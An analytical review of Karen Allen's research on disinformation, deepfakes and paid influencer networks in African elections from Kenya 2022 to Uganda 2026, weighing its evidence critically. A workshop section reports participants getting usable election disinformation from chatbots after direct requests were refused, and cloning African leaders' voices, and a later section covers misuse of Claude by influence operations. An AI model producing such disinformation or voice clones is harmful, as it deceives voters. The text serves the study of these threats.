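# Karen Allen on disinformation, deepfakes and elections in Africa

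## Karen Allen's work and the Kenyan election study

Karen Allen is a journalist and researcher who writes about online disinformation and foreign influence in African elections and conflicts. She does most of this work for the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research institute that publishes the commentary series ISS Today. Before that she spent 25 years at BBC News, with postings in Kenya, South Africa and Afghanistan, according to her World Bank profile. Towards the end of her BBC career she took a master's degree in international relations and contemporary war at King's College London, where she later became a visiting scholar in the Department of War Studies.

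She has worked at the ISS as a consultant and as a senior adviser leading a programme on emerging threats. Her reporting background shows in her research. Much of her evidence on elections comes from interviews with the people who ran the campaigns, which she uses alongside data from specialist analysts.

### Studies and opinion articles

Her publications on the subject are of two kinds, and they carry different weight. A few are long, co-written studies. The rest are short articles in which Allen gives her own reading of events. The main ones, in order of date:

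- September 2022, article. Four weeks after Kenya's general election, Allen gave an early view of it in the Institute for Security Studies' *Just who is stirring up disinformation in Africa?* (2022).
- July 2023, study. Allen, le Roux and Beti (2023), in *A question of influence*, examined the same election at length. Jean le Roux is a disinformation researcher attached to the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, and Bonface Beti is a security analyst in Kenya. The ISS published the report and credits its standing donors: the Hanns Seidel Foundation, the European Union, the Open Society Foundations and five European governments.
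- From August 2023, two articles. Allen summarised the Kenyan findings in the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa, beware the dangers that digital influence poses for elections*, then drew lessons for South Africa in the Institute for Security Studies' *Risks of digital influence*.
- September 2024, article. Allen wrote for the ISS on video games as a vehicle for Russian influence.
- December 2024, study. Allen and le Roux reported for the ISS on South Africa's May 2024 election.
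- 2025, study. Allen and Nehring (2025), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa*, compared the two continents for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation (hence "the KAS study"). Christopher Nehring, a German disinformation researcher, covered Europe and Allen covered Africa. They gathered cases that others had found and collected no new social media data.
- Most recent, articles. Her latest pieces for the Institute for Security Studies deal with AI-generated content in elections, online xenophobia and the use of AI in influence campaigns, among other things.

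Allen and Nehring acknowledge that donor-supported research looking for foreign interference tends to find it. The Kenyan study's main finding went against this tendency, which counts in its favour.

### The basic terms

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Before the 2023 election in the Democratic Republic of Congo, somebody circulated doctored images of the candidate Denis Mukwege to insinuate that he was gay. Allen and Nehring cite an investigation by Code for Africa, which found 11 such videos with about 441,000 views.

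Misinformation is false content that people pass on without meaning to deceive. The same claim can be both. During Kenya's 2022 campaign a story went round that Nic Cheeseman, a British professor who studies Kenyan politics, was on a "Twitter payroll" for one of the candidates. Whoever made that up to discredit him was spreading disinformation, and a Kenyan who believed it and reposted it was spreading misinformation. (Cheeseman himself called it a misinformation campaign, which is a little loose, since a campaign implies intent.)

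A deepfake is audio, video or imagery made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. In Sudan in 2023, an anonymous TikTok account posted "leaked recordings" in the voice of Omar al-Bashir, the deposed president. BBC reporters found that one recording matched the wording and rhythm of a broadcast by a Sudanese commentator two days earlier. Someone had apparently run the commentator's speech through voice-conversion software. Allen and Nehring use the word more broadly, applying it also to videos from Burkina Faso in which invented, computer-generated "pan-Africanists" urged support for the military junta.

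A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing or recaptioning real footage. Before the Kenyan vote, TikTok users shared a 2013 speech by Barack Obama as if it were a new message to Kenyans.

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a public believes, usually with its sponsor hidden. The material it spreads doesn't have to be false. In South Africa, the public relations firm Bell Pottinger, working for the wealthy Gupta brothers, promoted the phrase "white monopoly capital" and used fake Twitter accounts to stir up racial tension. Astroturfing, one method used in such operations, makes a paid or coordinated campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. In 2022, for example, Kenyan influencers hired groups of university students to promote a client's message.

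The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake. Supporters of Sudan's army said that recordings of the rival commander known as Hemedti were AI-generated and that he was dead, but a forensic investigation found the recordings authentic. In Mauritius in November 2024, the authorities dismissed leaked phone calls as AI fakes and shut down social media days before an election, which the prime minister lost. Allen and Nehring treat this as the one African case where AI disinformation seems to have been decisive, because the denial backfired. That is a strong claim, given that they also call the effect of any single piece of AI content nearly impossible to measure.

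### Influence for sale in Kenya, 2022

Kenyans voted on 9 August 2022 in a tight race between William Ruto, then deputy president, and Raila Odinga, whom the outgoing president, Uhuru Kenyatta, supported. Many observers expected foreign manipulation. The British firm Cambridge Analytica had worked for Kenyatta in 2013 and 2017 and had played on voters' ethnic fears. Allen found that such firms were absent in 2022 and that a local trade in paid influence had developed instead.

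Allen and colleagues studied that trade by examining more than eight million documents from Facebook and Twitter (now X) and interviewing influencers and people who had observed their work, including the investigative journalist John-Allan Namu. Their data team concluded that both the Ruto and the Odinga campaigns used automated accounts, or bots. According to The Elephant's *Rise in Disinformation and Influence Operations* (2024), the evidence included high scores on Botometer, a tool that estimates how far a Twitter account behaves like a machine. These scores are probabilities and cannot identify who paid for an account, so it is safer to say that bots worked in favour of both candidates.

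Interviewees described a tiered market in which a well-known person could earn about US$1,000 to US$2,000 for a tweet and similar amounts for launching a hashtag. The Elephant gives a wider range for a hashtag, from US$770 to US$7,000. Influencers have a reason to exaggerate their rates, and Allen writes only that they "reportedly" earned thousands of dollars a day. But other reporting supports the general picture. In The Star's *Social media role in political disinformation, smear campaigns* (2022), an influencer named James described the hiring process seven months before the vote. The Borneo Bulletin's *Election influencers for hire* reports that AFP journalists found administrators of popular Facebook pages and Twitter accounts renting them out.

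Together, these accounts show how an astroturfing job worked. A politician, or more often a go-between, commissioned the work without a signed contract. The influencer then set up a WhatsApp group with a graphic designer, some content creators and the owner of the most influential account. Some of the graphics came from the politician, and James said his group toned down the more sensitive ones. Students and bots then helped spread the agreed message at scale. To widen their reach, influencers ran follow trains, in which many accounts follow one another so they all look popular. They also used hashjacking, attaching a message to a hashtag that is already popular for another reason. Others ran sock puppets, which are accounts in the names of invented people.

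The client paid for a carefully built network, and Allen adds that its members often had no idea they were the product. Journalists could also be drawn in by engaging with a trending hashtag. It may not have taken many tweets to make one trend. On 16 December 2021, a hashtag meant to frighten Kikuyu voters about a Ruto presidency trended in Kenya with over 1,000 tweets by The Star's count, most of them from faceless accounts that looked like bots.

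Many of the sellers were product influencers, who normally promote merchandise and switched to politics for the election season. Some took money from opposing candidates at the same time. Allen and colleagues concluded from this that the trade was driven more by money than by ideology. That is persuasive about the sellers, but it leaves out the buyers, who were presumably paying to win. The finding matters mainly because a network that works for anyone who pays can work for a foreign government or a criminal group next time. At least one influencer told the ISS that they had been shaping the narrative of several African elections for years.

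The content could do damage whatever the motive. Pro-Ruto influencers promoted a "deep state" story in which Kenyatta's administration had captured the media, the police and the courts. This helped distance Ruto from a government in which he was still deputy president. A related campaign, the Hustler Nation Intelligence Bureau, invited followers to name and shame supposed enemies of the state. Allen calls its extremes digital vigilantism. One leading influencer picked public fights with newspapers and broadcasters. His associates described this as a "deliberate tactic" to gain attention but denied that they wanted to weaken the press.

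### How far the findings reach

Kenya's operations may not have been entirely homegrown. In September 2022 Allen quoted the data journalist Odanga Madung, who thought they were "100% homegrown", but by the following summer she was describing them as "largely" so. The OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes a recorded sales presentation in late July 2022 in which Tal Hanan, a foreign cyber contractor, clicked through the private Telegram chats of Ruto's digital strategist, Dennis Itumbi. The demonstration does not establish that Hanan ran a campaign in Kenya or changed any votes. But a break-in of that sort leaves no trace in public posts, so analysing eight million of them could not have ruled it out.

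The study is also limited because its Facebook and Twitter data would have left out false content on TikTok. Kenya's Election Observation Group later confirmed 483 incidents of false content between October 2022 and June 2023, and 18 per cent of them were on TikTok.

We also don't know whether any of this changed the result. One influencer told the ISS, "We knew that this election was going to be won on tech," but he sold tech for a living. Only about a third of Kenyans were online in early 2023. The Supreme Court upheld Ruto's victory and found no meddling by foreign or local actors, though Allen rightly distinguishes meddling with a count from influencing voters. The study is good evidence that a market existed and of how it worked, but weak evidence about its effect on votes.

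Allen's advice from the Kenyan work, which she set out around the ISS launch seminar in August 2023, was mostly about people. She wanted a rigorous professional press to counterbalance the influencers, and more public awareness of how users unwittingly take part in someone else's campaign. She also favoured an "army for good" of civil society groups that organise before an election to find fake accounts, as some had done in Kenya. Allan Cheboi of Code for Africa pointed out that there was more money for influencers than for those working against them. Software helped only partly, because Kenyan operators quickly changed their language or switched to coded images. Relying on the press is also harder once influencers have spent a campaign telling voters that it is captured.

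All this happened before generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) was in wide use; ChatGPT came out nearly four months after the vote. Kenya's networks relied on students, WhatsApp groups and simple automation. One influencer told the researchers that generative AI tools would "greatly assist" his future campaigns. By November 2025 Amnesty International was warning of AI-driven manipulation ahead of Kenya's 2027 election, according to The Brief's *Kenya becoming a testing ground for AI-driven political manipulation, Amnesty warns* (2025).

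### Why Allen thinks African countries are vulnerable

Allen argued in September 2022 that disinformation can severely undermine a democracy where courts and the press are weak. In her account, Kenya withstood it partly because its court held firm and Odinga said he would respect the ruling, although he disagreed with it. Allen and Nehring stress that media freedom varies widely across the African Union's 55 members. South Africa has a robust press, while governing elites in Cameroon, Zimbabwe and Ethiopia may treat critical reporting as unpatriotic or as a security threat. Trust in traditional media is also low in many countries, which makes it easier for a fake news site or an influencer to seem equally credible.

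Digital literacy is harder to measure. Allen and Nehring cite a 2024 survey of some 500 people in five African countries by KnowBe4, a security training company. In that survey, 84 per cent relied mainly on social media for news and 82 per cent felt able to tell real news from fake. In earlier research that The Elephant cites, 75 per cent of Kenyan respondents said they found this difficult. Both figures may be right, since the samples differ, but neither measures skill. Allen and Nehring also concluded that literacy does not by itself reduce the effects of disinformation, which should lower expectations of voter education.

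Where data is expensive, someone on a small bundle has good reason to read a forwarded claim and skip the page that corrects it. But Allen and Nehring suggest that expensive data and poor networks may also help explain why they saw less AI disinformation in Africa than in Europe. Allen also warned that South Africa was vulnerable because it had more than twice as many social media users as Kenya. Better access alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and it may well enlarge the market she found in Kenya.

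Weak regulation is the condition that most directly affects research. Platforms enforce their own rules unevenly, and some Kenyan influencers boasted to the Institute for Security Studies of being banned "at least six times", according to its *Impact of digital influence on Africa’s elections*. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Meta's system for detecting hate speech performed poorly in Amharic and Oromo, the country's two most widely used languages. European law requires platforms to give researchers access to their data, but African researchers have no similar right. Allen and Nehring admit that the low number of AI cases recorded in Africa may partly reflect how little anyone has been able to investigate.

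## Deepfakes in the Nigerian and South African elections of 2023 and 2024

For the KAS study, Allen and Nehring reviewed press reports, case databases, surveys, laws and academic research, and added some expert interviews and one small experiment. The study covers more than 100 cases, but the count is imprecise. The main table includes American cases, such as fake images of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump, and lists the same Burkina Faso videos twice among its 17 African entries.

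A review like this can document that someone cloned a politician's voice, what the clip was for and who passed it on, but it can't show how common AI disinformation is. Most cases came to light only after they had become popular enough for a journalist or fact-checker to notice. Fakes that stay inside a closed group aren't counted, and detection software misses some AI content and flags some genuine content as AI. Allen and Nehring admit all of this, but they also call their selection "a representative choice of cases", which nobody could know without seeing all the cases. Reports of AI audio and video in Africa seemed to increase from January 2023, though they accept that this may only mean that more fact-checkers were looking, or that donors had become interested.

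### Nigeria, 2023

Nigerians voted in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out. No incumbent was running, and the winner, Bola Tinubu, faced two other strong candidates, Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi. Allen and Nehring write that there was "extensive use" of AI-driven content in the election, but they give no count.

Much of the fake material favoured Obi, who came third in the election. Videos appeared to show Nollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump endorsing him, and an AI-made Time magazine cover featuring him circulated in February. Hannah Ajakaiye, who investigated the fakes for the Institute for Security and Technology, thought that enthusiastic followers had made them, because the quality was too poor for a campaign to have commissioned. That is plausible, although a campaign could also have ordered rough work to hide its part. A BBC investigation found that Nigerian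 parties secretly gave influencers tens of thousands of dollars, or promised them government jobs, to promote stories and smear opponents.

Other fakes attacked candidates. One appeared to show Abubakar and his supporters planning to rig the election, and some linked candidates to terrorist groups. Allen and Nehring don't establish who made these or how many people saw them.

The Nigerian case described in the most detail probably involved no AI. A TikTok video appeared to show Babagana Zulum, the governor of Borno State, buying voter cards from people in camps for the displaced. A well-known influencer reposted it and demanded that the president and the electoral commission act. The fact-checking site Dubawa reported that the same video had already circulated in July 2022, and that the "voter cards" were vouchers meant to stop people drawing rations twice. This makes the video a cheapfake,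 as Allen and Nehring say in their text, but their table lists it as AI-generated. They also repeat a claim that the influencer's post had 300,000 reactions and just over 60,000 views, which can't be right.

### South Africa, 2024

South Africans voted on 29 May 2024, and the African National Congress (ANC) lost the parliamentary majority it had held for 30 years. Two of its rivals appear in many of the fakes. The uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) party, which includes former president Jacob Zuma, was less than six months old. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF) is a far-left party led by Julius Malema. Most of the AI content that fact-checkers came across impersonated politicians and celebrities, according to Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024).

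The most widely shared deepfake was a video of Donald Trump urging South Africans to vote for MK. It began on TikTok. On 9 March Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, shared it on X, as Van Damme recounts in *Disinformation, governance and the South African election*. Her post drew more than 150,000 views and a "manipulated media" label from X, according to DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa’s 2024 elections* (2024). She included several laughing emojis, so she presumably knew the video was fake. Two users replied with their own fakes of Trump, one recommending the Inkatha Freedom Party and the other the EFF. Fact-checkers used a reverse image search of screenshots to trace the footage to a 2017 NBC News interview. Someone used the same interview for a fake in which Trump berates Nigerians. Allen and Nehring report that most of the reposting came from people who already supported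 MK.

In another video the American rapper Eminem appeared to curse the ANC and back the EFF, whose flag appeared across the lower half of the screen. Copies were posted on X in February, March and April. The footage came from a 2009 interview in which he never mentioned the party. After the video disappeared from TikTok, an account called Flipside Radar reposted it on Instagram as "humour", and Instagram added a warning that fact-checkers had found it false. The Oxford Internet Institute, writing before the vote, attributed the post to the EFF. Allen and Nehring, however, found that supporters of both the EFF and MK had spread the video, and that its origin was hard to determine.

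A fake video of Joe Biden also went viral, though it is not among the five South African entries in their table. In it, he threatened immediate sanctions if the ANC won and said he would declare South Africa an "enemy state". Rall (2024) reported on 3 May, in *Viral video of President Joe Biden threatening sanctions on SA*, that fact-checkers had identified it as AI-generated. According to The Citizen's *US president did not warn of sanctions if ruling ANC wins*, the video spread from TikTok to Facebook and X, and readers also sent it to Africa Check's WhatsApp tip line. So it had reached private messages, where nobody can count views. It isn't obvious whom the video was meant to help, since a threat from Washington could just as easily have rallied voters to the ANC. In a second fake, Biden laughed along to a controversial EFF song.

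The other South African entries are still images. On 18 May an opponent of Western Cape independence posted a picture on X showing white men in military dress overpowering black South Africans. Allen and Nehring read it as an attempt to stir up racial anger over land. A set of images, apparently supporting the EFF's message, showed buses with party insignia burning in Cape Town. Another image showed Malema crying. DFRLab found a version from 13 June, two weeks after the election, in which he holds a balloon marked "9%", his party's share of the vote, as a joke about the result.

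An image can also become deceptive after its maker shares it. In April an artist posted a picture of a road covered in potholes below Table Mountain and labelled it as AI art. In May a Facebook user reposted it without the label, as if it were a photograph of "the other side of Cape Town".

Most of the video fakes were poor. Africa Check described robotic speech, glitchy faces and, in some cases, the watermark of the AI tool, yet people viewed these videos hundreds of thousands of times. Le Roux's explanation, in Africa Check's *AI-powered disinformation*, was that a fake doesn't have to be completely convincing, and that a really good deepfake takes time and money that its maker loses if people spot it. The article's example is a crude video of President Cyril Ramaphosa announcing an energy plan in 2023, which it calls a cheap fake. But Africa Check's election review lists what looks like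 the same video among its deepfakes. Crude face-swapping and lip-syncing fall on the border between the two categories, so any count of "AI fakes" depends partly on who classifies them.

### How much of the disinformation used AI

Allen and le Roux, in *Under the influence*, studied the South African campaign as a whole. Before the vote, Allen wrote in the Institute for Security Studies' *Elections will reveal SA's exposure to digital influence as a service* that researchers would watch for deepfakes and for techniques that trick a platform's algorithm. The researchers found little use of deepfakes but plenty of attempts to trick algorithms.

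Their sample held 1.2 million documents from X and over 177,000 from Facebook. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa's democracies must guard against local online influencer networks*, the MK and EFF communities, clusters of accounts that engaged with one another, were the loudest. The two parties went on to win about 15 and 10 per cent of the vote, so their share of the online conversation far exceeded their support. Both seem to have benefited from paid influencers, some of whom also believed in the cause. In Kenya, by contrast, Allen and colleagues had found mostly commercial motives. The Democratic Alliance (DA), the main opposition party before the election, put more of its money into ordinary political advertisements, which at least show voters who is paying.

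*How did online disinformation shape South Africa's May 2024 election?*, from the Institute for Security Studies, reports that the disinformation started long before voting day and that the Electoral Commission was a main target. Separate monitoring by the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change found MK-aligned accounts coordinating to discredit the commission in the first half of March, according to allAfrica's *Will South Africa's Voters Survive the Disinformation Deluge?* (2024). Some rumours about voting were old, including one that if you stayed at home, your vote would automatically go to the ruling party. DFRLab found identical claims from 2011.

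Another campaign portrayed the DA as racist. Influencers and coordinated accounts shared nearly 80,000 posts with hashtags such as #stopdaracism, according to Centrum Balticum's *Russia uses online influence campaigns to shape politics in South Africa*.

The tactics included follow trains and hashjacking, also seen in Kenya, and rage bait, or provoking people so that their angry replies increase a post's reach. One of South Africa's top influencers told the ISS that he had picked fights with Kenyan users over national rivalries to build an audience, and was trying the same in Botswana, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Others mentioned approaches from Malawi and Sierra Leone. As in Kenya, the influencers had reason to exaggerate.

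The same caution applies to their claims about Russia. One influencer said that Russian agents had paid him up to R50 (about US$2.70) for each post he liked, to "destabilise" the country. The Institute for Security Studies could not verify this, and the study had not set out to identify foreign campaigns. Yet Plaut (2026), in *Russia and South Africa’s elections*, cites the study as finding "a multitude of Russian attempts" to influence the election, and describes it as work for the BBC. Influencers' accounts of their own clients are not enough evidence for that finding.

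The best available figure for AI content comes from Real411, a website where voters could report suspect election material to the non-profit Media Monitoring Africa. Seven of some 250 complaints, just under 3 per cent, concerned AI content. The data firm Murmur Intelligence traced the spread of key AI items for the ISS and found that interest in them peaked and then dropped rapidly. Much of the material had appeared months before the vote. Election monitors particularly fear a deepfake released in the last 48 hours before the vote, when there is no time to expose it, but none of the prominent South African examples fits that description.

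That 3 per cent is a share of complaints, and people complain only about what they notice and distrust. Researchers can't work out the share for the 1.2 million documents from X, because platforms don't routinely add AI labels that they could search for. WhatsApp is missing altogether. DGAP's *South Africa* puts its use at 84 per cent of the population and notes that researchers have no way to study what circulates there. Still, Africa Check reached a similar conclusion from its own casework, in which most of the false information had nothing to do with AI. Its staff mainly found real pictures with false captions, bogus "leaked" memos and invented headlines. In one case, posts passed off a May Day gathering in the Caribbean as an MK rally.

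### Testing the tools on African subjects

The fakes of 2024 were crude, but more determined people might have made more convincing ones with the same tools. Allen and Nehring suspected that AI companies' election safeguards worked mainly for American politics. On 4 November 2024 they held a workshop in Johannesburg to test whether popular AI tools would produce political disinformation about Africa more readily than about the West.

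The participants, most of whom joined online, were journalists, researchers and students. Most had worked on disinformation in Africa, but the organisers wanted people without expertise in AI or computer science. The study doesn't give their number. Over one to two hours they worked through prepared tasks on African and Western subjects, experimented freely and compared notes. They also wrote up what they had seen. They used whichever tools they had access to, including the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, Meta's Llama, the Chinese model Qwen, image generators and the voice-cloning software ElevenLabs.

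Participants got usable disinformation from every chatbot, although the chatbots refused simple, direct requests. Chinese models had the fewest restrictions. Participants were most impressed by subtly slanted, nearly true text, and less by outright invention. They also cloned the voices of several African heads of state and used the clones to make false statements. The voice tools refused to imitate Donald Trump or Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, but allowed imitations of African leaders and members of the German government.

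The German result complicates the paper's conclusion that the safeguards neglect Africa. That conclusion seems right, but a filter that leaves German ministers unprotected doesn't simply favour the West. It may protect hardly anyone beyond a short list of world-famous people, which would include few African politicians.

Allen and Nehring call the exercise preliminary. They publish no tally of how often each tool refused, so a reader can't tell how large the gap was. The participants knew what the organisers expected to find. Nobody showed the results to voters, so the judgement that subtle text works best is the participants' own. AI companies have since replaced most of these models, so someone would need to repeat the test to know whether the gap remains.

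### Genuine recordings dismissed as fakes

Sudan is an example of how fakes can make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In March 2024 a broadcaster's X account shared an AI-made recording of the head of the army ordering the killing of civilians. About 230,000 accounts viewed it, and well-known politicians passed it on. Another fake recording, of a supposed coup plot, reached mainstream media before its maker said he had only wanted to show how easy it was. People who had heard such fakes may have found it reasonable when army supporters claimed that Hemedti's genuine recordings were AI-generated.

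The same excuse failed in Mauritius. The leaked calls involved senior politicians, police officers, journalists and diplomats. In one, a senior officer allegedly asked a doctor to alter a report on a death in custody, which led to a judicial investigation. Allen and Nehring think AI disinformation was decisive here, but they also treat the recordings as genuine, so the only AI disinformation in the case is the false claim that AI made them. Voters could have turned against the prime minister because of what they heard on the calls, because the authorities lied about them, or because the government shut down social media. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and I'd give the first at least as much weight as the second.

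Allen and Nehring record no comparable denial by a candidate in Nigeria or South Africa, but a more general doubt did surface. When Africa Check posted a TikTok video to correct the rumour about votes going to the ruling party, one user asked how anyone could know that the fact-checkers were genuine. The video's presenter, "Zanele", was AI-generated, which may have added to the doubt.

### The dispute over election results

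In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, argue that people overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 results.

Several South African examples fit the first finding. The depiction of Malema crying was satire, and one small party openly used two fanciful AI images to contrast a ruined Cape Town with a thriving one. But the pothole picture shows the weakness of judging by intent, because its maker was honest and the person who reposted it may not have been.

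Allen and Nehring cite Kapoor and Narayanan and agree that the impact of AI disinformation in 2024 "was different from what was expected". They add that it was underestimated in some places, including India, Indonesia and "many African countries". They give no African evidence for this, and later in the study they conclude that AI disinformation stayed limited in quantity, quality and impact during 2023 and 2024. Their one decisive African case is Mauritius. The claim of underestimation could still be true, since much of what happens in WhatsApp groups goes unseen.

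Nehring and the researcher Mateusz Łabuz have proposed measuring the effect of a last-minute deepfake by comparing the final polls before it appeared with the official result. The method needs reliable late polls, and it can't separate the deepfake's effect from that of anything else that happened in those days. It also misses slower effects, as Nehring and Łabuz acknowledge. Allen and Nehring report no such comparison for an African election.

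DFRLab found no evidence that AI content affected the South African result. The fake Trump video is unlikely to have contributed much to MK's vote share of nearly 15 per cent at its first national election, because Zuma-Sambudla shared it more than eleven weeks before the vote and it circulated mainly among people who already supported the party. The South African evidence better supports the view that the influence of deepfakes has been overestimated. In Nigeria the question is open, because nobody has measured the volume of fakes or their effect.

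Even a widely seen fake may not change many votes. Allen and Nehring cite research by Dani Madrid-Morales and Herman Wasserman, who found that Africans' existing views of world events shaped their opinions more than social media messages did. Guy Berger, a former UNESCO director, told them that many rural audiences rely on government-controlled radio and are used to discounting biased news, but he didn't know whether they treat social media the same way. Neither point comes from testing how voters react to a deepfake. The 2021 World Risk Poll, in which 51 per cent of East Africans surveyed expected AI to be mostly harmful, doesn't measure this either, since it had no questions about disinformation.

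South Africa's count of seven complaints in 2024 is also a poor basis for predicting how much AI content will appear in later elections. Le Roux's argument that a good deepfake wasn't worth the trouble depended on what it cost to make one, and costs were already falling. Allen and Nehring report that the price of running a fully automated fake news website dropped from US$400 in 2023 to US$105 in 2024.

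## AI in influence campaigns in Uganda, Kenya, South Africa and Central Africa

### Uganda's election of January 2026

Ugandans voted on 15 January 2026, and official results gave President Yoweri Museveni a seventh term with 71.65 per cent of the vote. His main opponent, the singer-turned-politician Robert Kyagulanyi, known as Bobi Wine, received 24 per cent. That November, Allen described the online contest in the Institute for Security Studies article *Uganda's Digital Duel Reveals the Latest Election Manipulation Tactics* (2026). She drew on a study commissioned by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which combined social media data, open-source investigation and field research in Uganda. She called the study "upcoming", and the full version seems not to have been published by early December. Until it is, outsiders can't check how the researchers identified the networks. Allen also gives no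 count of the AI content.

The researchers mapped the accounts that created and spread political material and found two rival camps in what Allen calls a "digital duel". One supported Museveni's National Resistance Movement (NRM), in power since 1986, and the other supported Wine's National Unity Platform (NUP). Both used "buzzers", Allen's term for sock puppets whose operators are often paid. The NUP faced tight state control of information and relied on coordinated reposting and on supporters abroad. The NRM used influencers partly to unite its factions.

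The NRM ran the more elaborate operation. State-aligned influencers took over a popular YouTube entertainment channel and used it to present the NRM as a party for the young. They streamed rallies, turned the footage into election explainers and passed these to influencers paid by the party, who posted them as neutral reporting. A network with at least nine hubs repackaged the material as "The Longest Online Rally", and some of what it spread was deepfakes or real videos taken out of context. In a separate campaign, "Jazz with Jajja", ordinary Ugandans could supposedly question Museveni, but the organisers packed the audience with paid influencers.

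AI seems to have played a small part in this. The article's summary line attributes AI-generated content to "rival political networks", but Allen's domestic example comes from the pro-NRM network, and she doesn't describe the deepfakes or estimate how many people saw them. Gore also reported altered images and manipulated videos early in the campaign in *How AI-Driven Misinformation Threatens Uganda's 2026 Elections* (2026). But the payroll, the buzzers and the captured channel would have worked without AI. For the 2021 election, an employee of a government liaison office said he had created more than 40 sock puppets to promote the NRM.

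House of Seshat, an African research institute, separately studied the same election, analysing more than 1.1 million posts from TikTok, X and Facebook. Musoke (2026) reports in *Memes, shutdowns and Museveni's seventh term* that the institute's researchers also found coordinated amplification. But the most active account in political discussion on X was Grok, the platform's chatbot, with more than 2,000 posts. Grok replies when users tag it with a question, so no campaign had to pay for those posts. Some users passed on its answers even when they were wrong. A researcher involved told Musoke that Grok wrote these posts in the weeks after the vote, but the data ended on 22 January, a week after the vote, so the count probably includes earlier posts.

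Before the 2021 election, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung cited an estimate of 2.5 million active social media users in Uganda. The communications regulator now counts more than 11 million. Most of them watch and repost. Nearly half of the political activity on X consisted of reposts, and 20 accounts drew more than 82 per cent of political engagement on TikTok. This makes one large channel more useful than hundreds of small accounts, which may be why the NRM's influencers wanted one.

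The government also cut off the internet on 13 January, two days before the vote. Full service returned only on 26 January, according to CommBox's *No Signal, no Voice*. The shutdown limited what any online campaign, whether or not it used AI, could do in the final days.

### Anti-immigrant content in South Africa

South Africa held local elections on 4 November 2026. In the months before, March and March, an anti-immigration movement led by Jacinta Ngobese-Zuma, planned weekly protests. Allen wrote about its supporters in allAfrica's *South Africa's Anti-Immigration Movement Raises the Stakes On Social Media* (2026). Some TikTok videos showed the leader of another anti-immigrant movement, Insizwa Nobunsizwa, challenging a police officer who was trying to stop the harassment of foreigners. Allen thought the videos were "clearly AI-generated", yet they circulated widely. Viewers could enjoy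 the confrontation without believing it had happened. The message also matched real activists' posts, including a TikTok video with the words "we are the police".

Much of the other material needed no AI. People shared footage of assaults on foreign nationals and compared Ngobese-Zuma to the anti-apartheid activist Winnie Madikizela-Mandela, although Madikizela-Mandela had condemned xenophobic attacks in 2008. Monitors counted about 3.6 million mentions of the campaign between January and July, presumably including posts by critics, and identified some 15 Facebook and X accounts that boosted it. Allen adds that the potential reach "may run into billions", but South Africa has only a little over 60 million inhabitants, and such estimates usually add up the followers of every account that posts, so they count the same people many times.

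Fact-checks by Africa Check from the same months describe one AI fake that encouraged anger at immigrants and their employers, and another that made protesters look worse. allAfrica's *Video of Woman Saying She 'Cannot Work With South Africans' Ai-Generated* (2026) covers the first, a video that appeared to show a woman refusing to work with South Africans. Some posts added that she had been fined R250,000 for employing undocumented foreigners. The second followed protests around Bloemfontein in May that had turned into looting that targeted immigrants. It was an image of looters carrying off a coffin and a headstone, according to allAfrica's *No, Viral Photo of Protestors in South Africa 'Looting Coffins' Is Fake* (2026).

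A third example was a cheapfake, a graphic video of a beating that people shared as a xenophobic attack in Johannesburg in June. allAfrica's *Old Video Falsely Linked to Xenophobic Attacks in South Africa* (2026) explains that someone had filmed it months earlier in another province. Mobs were attacking African migrants when the video was shared, which made the false caption believable.

Allen sees a "strong correlation" between online content and offline events. Police arrested 69 people when an anti-immigration march in the Eastern Cape turned violent in July. But posts about a march will increase that day whether or not they helped cause it. Nobody has measured how much AI content added to the violence.

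### Allen's reading of Anthropic's threat report

In *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (Institute for Security Studies, October 2026), Allen turned to how influence campaigns produce their material. Her main source was *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the American AI company Anthropic described people who had misused its Claude models.

Allen's central claim is that AI now serves "as a scaling tool" as well as a means of making deceptive content. The Kenyan influencers of 2022 needed a team to make one message look popular, but one person with a chatbot can now turn a list of talking points into 50 differently worded posts, or rewrite a news story for readers with opposing politics. None of this requires a deepfake, and the posts may even be accurate, but they deceive readers about who is speaking and how many people agree.

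Anthropic's cases support Allen's claims about producing disinformation more than her claims about its influence, because most of the campaigns reached few people. The company rated the campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means that content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The table lists the influence operations with an African target.

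| Target | Who used Claude | Who was behind it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking media coordinator in Bangui | The Russian state, stated as a finding | Category Four |
| Democratic Republic of Congo, among others | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Unknown clients; no evidence of government direction | Category Two |
| Kenya | One person who also marketed retail brands | Unknown; "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition | Category One |
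| Sudan and the Muslim Brotherhood | One person running a long campaign | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, with high confidence | Category Three |
| Audiences of Sputnik Africa | An individual supplying the outlet | Russian state media, with high confidence | No overall rating |

Allen omits these ratings from her descriptions of the cases, which also differ from Anthropic's account in other ways. She writes that investigators in the Central African Republic found "a web of fake radio stations". Anthropic describes one real station, Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on FM. Investigators from the project All Eyes on Wagner had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017.

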